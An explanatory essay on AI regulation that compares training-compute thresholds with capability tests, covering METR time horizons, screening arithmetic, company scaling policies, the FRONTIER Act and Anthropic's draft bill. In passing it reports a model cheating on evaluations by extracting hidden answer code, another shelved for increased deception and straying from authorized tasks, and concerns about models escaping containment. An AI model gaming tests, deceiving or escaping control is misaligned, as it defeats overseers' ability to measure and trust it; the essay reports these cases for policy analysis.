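# Compute thresholds as screens and capability tests as deciding tests in AI regulation

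## What training compute and capability tests measure

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which an AI model triggers some legal consequence. A capability test examines what a model can do. Lawmakers look to both to separate a small number of advanced models from the rest, because the harms that worry them most, such as help with a biological weapon or automated attacks on computer networks, require a level of ability that most models lack. The two tools measure different things at different times, and there is a long-running argument in AI regulation over which should determine what a developer has to do.

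### Counting the arithmetic

A large language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps as the model processes text. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that training takes, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication.

People often mistake that total for a speed, because chip makers advertise their products in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the conversion for the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week of running at that rate comes to about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP (10^20 is a one followed by twenty zeros). *Toward a Federal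 Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, also mixes up the two, defining FLOPs as operations "per second" while discussing thresholds that count totals.

Nobody has to watch the chips to get a usable figure. For a language model the standard estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter each time the model reads a token in training. Predicting the next token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

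Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 x (4 x 10^11) x (1.5 x 10^13), or 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP. About 190,000 A100s running at full speed would take a week to do this much computation. The total is above the European threshold of 10^25 and well below the American threshold of 10^26, the two most used in law. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens.

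There is no agreed standard for which operations count toward the total. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from broad data. The EU's AI Act also counts later activities meant to raise the model's abilities before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic training text. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, partly because it usually added only around 1 percent to the total when they wrote and partly because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

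The case for counting training compute rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute grows along with parameters and data. Practical abilities, which are what regulators care about, tend to improve too, but less evenly.

### Testing an agent

An agent is a model set up to run programs, read files, look at the results and try again. The software that makes this possible is called scaffolding. To test an agent, evaluators give it a task and tools, let it work up to some limit, and score what it produces.

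*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation nonprofit METR keeps up to date, describes how the best-known capability tests work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a success criterion that a program can check. Evaluators first try the model on a small practice set to choose suitable scaffolding and fix failures unrelated to ability. This process, called elicitation, is meant to draw out the model's best performance. They then run the model six independent times on every task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and people review the runs in which the model may have gamed the scoring.

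A list of a thousand passes and failures is hard to use, so METR boils it down to one number, the time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The idea is to grade each task by how long it takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the same tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then fits a curve to the model's results. In simplified form the curve is:

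p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the task's length in human time, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. In a hypothetical case where h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though the name misleads many readers into thinking it measures how long an agent can run on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50 percent is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and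 had mixed results on the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on November 20, 2026. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR had added GPT-5 to its chart only fifteen months earlier, at two hours. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the new suite contains much longer tasks than the old one, but that difference doesn't account for a jump from two hours to a week.

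Time horizons measure AI capability on an uneven scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The scale also has few tasks at its upper end. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or longer among the 228 in the suite it used before the November update, and it later marked readings above 16 hours as unreliable. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's ability. Such a result shows what a model can do at a minimum, but it is much less useful to a regulator who needs to know that a model *cannot* do something.

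Scoring can affect a test's result as much as the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

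Some work has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the November update tested models on tasks that call for judgment. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

### The two measures side by side

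A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training begins, so it can work out the compute in advance and correct the figure afterwards. A capability test requires a model that is at least partly trained. METR has examined an early checkpoint, a saved copy of an unfinished model, but even a checkpoint exists only after the developer has spent much of the money.

| | Training compute | Capability test of an agent |
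|---|---|---|
| Before training | An estimate from the planned parameters and tokens | Nothing to test; only forecasts |
| During training | A running count | Possible on checkpoints |
| After training | A final count, which the company that supplied the chips can help to verify | A full result |
| Cost | A calculation from figures the developer already has | One to two weeks or more per model at METR, plus the expense of building tasks and timing people on them |
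| What it leaves out | Better algorithms, the quality of the data, tools that someone adds later | Skills outside the task set, work without a checkable answer, ability that elicitation failed to draw out |

Neither training compute nor capability tests measure risk. How much harm a model does also depends on who gets hold of it and how well its targets defend themselves. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on drafting AI laws, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Testing a model's capabilities removes the need for the first proxy, but not the second.

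### Screens and deciding tests

Doctors have long used cheap, rough tests to decide who needs expensive, better ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people out of 10,000 have a certain cancer. A biopsy for everyone would be slow, costly and sometimes harmful, so doctors start with a blood test. It flags 90 of the 100 people who have the cancer and 495 of the 9,900 who don't. Doctors then perform 585 biopsies instead of 10,000 and use the results to decide whom to treat.

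The blood test is a screen, a cheap first criterion that selects cases for closer examination but doesn't decide their outcome. The biopsy is the deciding test because treatment depends on its result. The 495 healthy people with a positive blood test are false positives, and the 10 ill people with a negative one are false negatives.

Missing a cancer does more harm than flagging a healthy person. The 495 healthy people who were flagged have an unpleasant week before the biopsy clears them. Nobody re-examines the 10 people whose cancer the blood test missed, so no later step finds it. Doctors can lower the blood test's cut-off so that it misses only 2 people, but it might then flag 1,980 healthy ones, raising the number of biopsies to 2,078. The biopsy, which is the deciding test, also makes mistakes. If it overlooked one cancer in thirty, it would send home 3 of the 90 people with cancer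 whom the blood test had flagged.

In AI regulation, a false negative is a dangerous model that a screen or test misses, and a false positive is a harmless model that it flags. Heim and Koessler want compute to serve as an "initial filter", with evaluations of the model informing which safeguards its developer must adopt. How much a false positive matters depends on what happens when a model exceeds the compute threshold. If the model only has to be tested, the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money. If the full set of duties applies immediately, there is no follow-up test to correct the mistake.

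### How compute entered the law

The first compute threshold appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. The order also defined the models it targeted by their abilities. This definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples included making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

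A developer could not easily tell from that wording whether its model qualified. For the reporting duties, the order therefore set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. Companies above the threshold had to notify the government of their training plans, report how they protected the model's weights (the learned parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

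By then, according to CSIS, the order's placeholder threshold had become a benchmark for the negotiators of the EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, and it remains the reference point for most US state bills. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the order's threshold. This lower threshold covers many more models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen were between the two thresholds.

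American legislators kept the 10^26-operation threshold and began adding financial criteria. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that met both the compute threshold and a training cost above $100 million, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, combines the same compute threshold with annual developer revenue of at least $500 million, and New York's RAISE Act ended up with the same combination. A pending Michigan bill uses the developer's spending on compute instead of a count of operations. Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting a law on frontier models (the most advanced ones), according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

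There are four positions on what should determine regulatory duties. Some people would use training compute to select which models to test, and capability tests to decide the duties. Others would set the duties by compute alone, accepting a cruder threshold because everyone can know it in advance. A third group would drop the compute threshold and judge every model by its capabilities. A fourth would impose the duties on companies above a certain size, whichever models they train.

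## The case for screening by compute and deciding by tests

In a two-stage regime, a developer that plans a training run above the compute threshold notifies the regulator and tests the resulting model. It must adopt costly safeguards only if the tests find dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest case for this arrangement. They concede that compute is a very crude measure of risk, but argue that this does little damage as long as crossing the threshold triggers only light or reversible duties.

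### What makes compute a good filter

Heim and Koessler give six reasons for using training compute as the initial filter. The first is that compute correlates with risk, and the other five would matter little without it. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm if misused. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so failures matter more.

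Compute is also easy to calculate and hard to cheat on. A developer could train a model to fail a known benchmark while keeping the underlying skill, but cutting the training compute, with the same algorithm and architecture, produces a weaker model. Better algorithms allow the same ability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary technical progress, not evasion. That is fair about motives, but a dangerous model below the threshold is equally dangerous whether or not its developer meant to evade the rule.

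Timing matters most for security, because someone who steals a model's weights during training, or just after it, may have the model before anyone has tested what it can do. Developers know a run's approximate compute before it starts, so a rule based on compute, unlike one based on test results, can require strong security from the first day of training.

The two remaining reasons are that outsiders can check compute and that it rises with the cost of training. A cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and for 10^25 about $7 million. A high threshold therefore exempts universities and most start-ups without anyone having to define a start-up. The exemption shrinks over time, because the computation that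 a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling roughly every two years.

Heim and Koessler also ranked eleven possible metrics, from the number of parameters to the number of users. They rated capability evaluations above compute for correlation with risk, but well below it for resistance to cheating. These ratings are their own first-pass judgments, not measurements.

### Why compute should not choose the safeguards

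Compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, as does error with capability, and capability with risk. Some abilities get worse as models grow before they get better, and others seem to appear suddenly. The correlation between compute and risk can therefore be weaker than any of the three. If each were a hypothetical 0.8 and the links formed a simple linear chain, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 x 0.8 x 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

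Heim and Koessler conclude from this that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and less final the duties a regulator should attach to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, similarly treats thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

Applied to AI, the rule sets different duties at each stage. Developers of models above the compute threshold would notify the regulator, evaluate the model's capabilities and assess its risks. They would also take a few precautions, mainly protecting the weights, which they could relax if the model turned out to be harmless. The evaluation results would then determine which lasting safeguards the model needed. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses an easily measured count as a screen. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union must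 assess the systemic risks they create.

Heim and Koessler would apply many duties regardless of compute, because a small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright as easily as a large one. They also accept that a compute threshold may impose duties directly if it is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies, such as a requirement that the largest cloud providers verify who their customers are.

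### Where the pass mark comes from

A deciding test needs a pass mark, which the test results don't provide. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish compute thresholds from capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, at which a developer must add safeguards before going further. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

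Older industries use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In principle this is the right kind of limit for AI too, because it limits the risk of harm directly. But aviation has decades of data on failures, while estimates of the risk from an AI model are still unreliable. A developer that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates.

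Koessler and colleagues therefore give risk thresholds an indirect role. A regulator or company first decides how much added risk is acceptable. It then maps how a model could lead to harm and estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit, given how many people would try to exploit it and what other obstacles they would face. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers test against it. They say companies had mostly asked whether an ability could cause a disaster rather than how likely it was to cause one, which can make capability thresholds too strict.

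In this scheme, compute never decides whether a developer may train or release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, takes much the same view. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a Forum brief, describes compute thresholds as "at best" an initial filter and capability thresholds as a workable compromise between compute and risk. The Forum's members would otherwise face duties on every large model, so their agreement is better evidence that developers would accept the scheme than that it is safe.

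### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose developers release 40 models, 8 dangerous and 32 harmless. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP catches 5 of the dangerous models and 5 of the harmless ones. A threshold of 10^25 catches 7 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones. The test detects 90 percent of the dangerous models it examines and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones.

With the threshold at 10^26, 3 dangerous models fall below it and go untested, and the test misses a tenth of the 5 above it, so the expected number missed is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. With the threshold at 10^25, 1 dangerous model falls below it and 7 are above it, so the expected number missed is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. The table compares these results with what would happen if regulators assigned duties by compute alone, or if evaluators tested every model.

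| Regime | Tests run | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models left with full duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, 10^26 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Compute alone, 10^25 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Screen at 10^26, then test | 10 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Screen at 10^25, then test | 25 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Test every model | 40 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

If compute alone decides, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 catches 2 more dangerous models but puts 13 more harmless ones under the full duties. Few legislatures would accept that. With a test behind the threshold, the same change requires 15 more tests but puts only 0.65 more harmless models under the full duties. A regulator can therefore set the threshold lower when it triggers a test than when it triggers the duties directly. Screening at 10^25 and then testing misses 1.7 dangerous models and burdens 0.9 harmless ones, while imposing duties directly at 10^26 misses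 3 and burdens 5.

The test misses some dangerous models that the compute threshold catches. With the threshold at 10^25, compute alone would miss only 1 dangerous model, because every model above the threshold would carry the safeguards. Someone who cared only about misses would choose that regime, even though the developers of 18 harmless models would have to apply the safeguards too.

The example also gives a reason to screen at all. Testing the 10 models above 10^26 finds 4.5 dangerous ones, about one for every two tests. Lowering the threshold adds 15 tests, which find 1.8 more, about one for every eight. Testing the remaining 15 models would find 0.9 more, about one for every seventeen.

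### When the arithmetic fails

The lower screen misses fewer dangerous models than direct duties at 10^26 only if the test detects more than 5 of the 7 dangerous models above the screen, or about 71 percent. Direct duties miss 3, while the lower screen misses 1 below its threshold plus any above it that the test fails to detect. A test that detected 60 percent would bring the total to 3.8. Heim and Koessler themselves warn that evaluators find it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, which could make false negatives common.

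Dangerous models must also be rare below the threshold. If 4 of the 8 were under 10^25, even a perfect test would leave 4 undetected. This condition has become harder to meet as developers have found ways to improve models that add little training compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, describes several of these methods but concludes that compute could still identify which models deserve scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise keeps compute as a useful "pre-screen" but denies that it can govern what happens after training. A screen needs only a rough ranking of models, so it can work with a weaker link between compute and ability than a threshold that determines duties can, though how much weaker is an empirical question.

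A second way into the regime would help catch models that the screen misses. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. In the example, if the regulator found the one dangerous model under 10^25 and had it tested, the expected misses would fall from 1.7 to 0.8. But the regulator would first need some reason to look at that model.

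The third condition is that testing takes little time and labor, and the number of models to test is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. At one to two weeks per model, a single team testing one model at a time would need between two and twelve years to test all the models above 10^25 FLOP. Regulators could hire more teams or rely on developers' own tests, but a thorough outside examination of every such model looks unlikely.

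Heim later addressed this problem in a study he co-authored for the European Commission's research centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They argue that the lower threshold would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On the invented figures, raising the threshold would let 1.8 additional dangerous models through. That may be the right choice if keeping the lower threshold would mean 25 hurried tests instead of 10 careful ones, because a drop in the test's detection rate could cancel the benefit of screening in more models.

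### Moving the threshold

Any compute threshold soon becomes outdated. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that pace, developers could use 10^25 FLOP to match what had required 10^26 two and a half years earlier. Other changes are reasons to raise the threshold. Tests may show that models of a certain size are harmless, defences may improve, and cheaper chips may bring small developers above a threshold that lawmakers meant for large ones.

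The article therefore argues that any compute threshold should be designed with a way to update it. It suggests that Congress could let an agency put a new threshold into force at once and take public comments afterwards. It also suggests mandatory reviews at fixed intervals, because a survey found that American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear timetable. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators review the threshold every couple of months, while Erben and colleagues suggest twice a year.

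Another option is a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one always set at a tenth of the largest known training run. This avoids bureaucratic delay, but it can exempt models from scrutiny for no good reason. If the largest run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 10^26, and a model trained on 5 x 10^25 FLOP would no longer be covered even though its abilities hadn't changed.

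Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the screen, which Erben and colleagues leave open. A regulator that wants early warning of new abilities should raise the threshold as the largest models grow. One that wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and test more models each year. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, recommends the first course, at least for catching a danger when it first appears. It proposes testing the models above the threshold and raising the threshold if they prove safe. The risk is that a dangerous ability that appears in the largest models reaches smaller ones a year or two later, when the threshold is too high to cover them.

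Changing the compute threshold may not be enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as a proxy that went wrong, because other kinds of training and the compute used to run a model have become more important. An agency would then need the power to change which compute counts towards the threshold, as well as the threshold itself.

Regulators who have the legal power to update a threshold may not use it. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without new legislation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and enforcement was due to begin in August. If nobody updates the threshold, the second stage can fill with models that don't need testing.

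### Does a second stage double the bureaucracy?

A sceptic could object that two stages mean two sets of paperwork. The developer has to account for its compute and then undergo an evaluation, and the regulator needs staff who can check both. A single rule, based on either compute or capability, would be simpler.

Transformer replies that most developers never reach the second stage. Dropping the compute threshold would require dangerous-capability tests on every new model, including thousands that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and the cost could put many start-ups out of business. This is a convincing answer to people who want tests alone. The worked example, in which the threshold avoids 15 tests, understates the benefit because it includes only 40 models.

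This argument is weaker against people who want compute alone, since their regime requires no tests to decide which duties apply. The case against their view depends on how much the duties cost. In the example, with the threshold at 10^25, testing 25 models spares 17.1 harmless ones from the full duties (18 minus 0.9). The tests save money overall if each costs less than about 68 percent of what the full duties would cost a harmless model's developer. If the duties consist of a notification and a published safety policy, the sceptics are right that a second stage wastes money. If they include months of delay, expensive security or limits on who may use the model, a test lasting a few weeks is well worth its cost. Heim and Koessler's rule allows for this by attaching the cheap duties directly to the compute threshold and using tests only to decide whether the expensive ones apply.

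Testing may also get cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will run evaluations, compile the reports and monitor for incidents, which would remove much of the routine labour. But under a two-stage regime, a developer could still contest the compute count and then the test result. The second dispute is much harder for a regulator to win, because two competent evaluators can examine the same model and reach different conclusions.

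## Proposals that combine the two layers

AI companies wrote two-stage rules for themselves before any legislature considered the idea, and bills now in Congress borrow from those rules. Most of the company rules and bills measure compute in the first stage. They differ more in the second stage, where someone must determine whether a model is dangerous and someone must act on that finding.

### Company policies

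The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, used compute to schedule tests. The company committed to testing a model for dangerous abilities each time its *effective compute* had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute adjusts the raw count of training operations for improvements in training methods. If a new method achieves with 10^25 FLOP what the old one needed 4 x 10^25 to achieve, effective compute has quadrupled even though the raw count is the same. Calculating the adjustment requires the company's own experiments, so a regulator would have trouble checking it.

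The second version, from October 2024, kept the fourfold increase as a trigger for full testing and added a second trigger, six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic had to apply stricter security and stronger safeguards against misuse if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to give people with basic technical training serious help with a biological weapon. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model had reached a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its testers could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

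The third version, from February 2026, weakened the consequences of a bad test result. Anthropic had earlier promised to hold back any model whose safeguards weren't ready, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped that promise and instead publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report.

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, also used compute as the screen and called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. The April 2025 version screens models with quick automated tests instead. If a model scores above a set threshold, specialists examine it in more depth. An internal Safety Advisory Group then advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether the model has reached one of two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open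 new ones. Models at either level need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. A quick test can catch a small but capable model that a compute threshold would miss, but the developer can't run it until there is a model to test.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

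An internal test did stop a release, but it didn't measure capability. A model can be less trustworthy than its predecessor without being more capable. If a law's deciding test measured only capability, a model like GPT-6.1 Astra could pass it. OpenAI also made the finding and chose to act on it itself, whereas the bills in Congress would involve outsiders in one or both of those steps.

### The FRONTIER Act

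Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill's screen is 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other substantial modification by the developer. Above that threshold, a developer's duties depend on the combined size of the developer and its affiliates over the previous three years.

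| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model it deploys; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development | Publish a safety framework and follow it; register; pay for a yearly audit; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
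| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment, with a report at least every six months |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said the purpose was to cover the handful of companies building the most powerful models and leave start-ups alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

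The size tests leave a gap because a company must meet both the revenue and the spending figure. A hypothetical lab that had raised $8 billion, spent $5 billion of it on training and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier because it had no revenue. The main duty in that tier is a report due when a lab deploys a model to outsiders, so if this lab used its models only internally, it would have very few duties until something went wrong.

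The second stage has no fixed capability test. Large developers choose their own risk thresholds and assess their own models against them, subject to minimum requirements that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write. For very large developers, an independent verification organization then judges whether the company has reduced "catastrophic risk" to an acceptable level. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

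- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This is a much looser standard than aviation's fixed limit, because the allowed risk rises with the expected benefits. A model expected to bring large gains in medicine could carry more risk of mass death than a less useful one and still pass. Two honest verifiers could also disagree widely about a model's benefits, which are at least as hard to estimate as its risks.

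The licensing rules give verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and the Under Secretary must approve its methods. It can lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill shields licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster, so their main risk is losing the licence.

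A verifier that finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. With or without a referral, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order lasts 45 days, and the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too pressing. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only with a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing and then go to court. Violating an order can cost $10 million per violation per day.

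These tests can add to a developer's burden but can't reduce it. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, if a model exceeds the compute threshold but testing then shows it to be harmless, its developer avoids the expensive duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer of a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations keeps every duty of its tier unless the threshold changes.

The Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms when setting the threshold, and these are a reason to lower it. If dangerous abilities spread to models trained on 5 x 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring those models under the bill. The bill requires a review only once every two years.

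*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in late August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had prompted him. Containment matters to a two-stage regime because the deciding test requires running the model, and an agent that escapes its test environment can do harm before there is a result.

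### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the draft put a framework Anthropic had promoted since June into legal form.

The draft's compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP for large developers, is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a company and its models. The company could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1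 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's controls.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, objected to the draft bill's compute threshold. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

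Sacks is right about the direction. If the cost of computation keeps halving every two years, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler priced at $7 million in 2024, will cost about $1.75 million in 2028, and many start-ups could afford that.

A low compute threshold doesn't have to cover small companies. A bill could combine 10^25 FLOP with a spending threshold like the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion, which would cover a mid-sized model from a rich laboratory but not an equally large one from a start-up. The size condition would have to keep excluding small companies as training gets cheaper, which depends on how the bill defines "large". Sacks would also have less reason to object if a model that tested as harmless could then leave the regime.

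Safety advocates objected to the draft's limits on the power to block models, which Hashim (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The Commerce Department could not block a model itself, but would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm blocking would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

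The FRONTIER Act, which safety advocates generally preferred, and Anthropic's draft both contain the figures of 50 people and $1 billion that led much of the news coverage. They differ in who makes the decision and when. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary acts first and the developer challenges the order afterwards, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until a judge has been persuaded. Because people can copy software in minutes, this sequence matters more than whether the harm threshold is 50 people or 20.

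Hashim also criticizes the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and never letting the Commerce Department set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, expects such evaluators to compete on price and on how little trouble they cause. This seems likely when the company being tested chooses and pays its evaluator, and the draft has nothing like the FRONTIER Act's threat of a lost licence to discourage it.

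Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days later. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the harm figures came directly from California's SB 53 and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He compared the court procedure for blocking a model to the way governments already deal with urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He argued that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He also promised to revise the clauses that override state laws.

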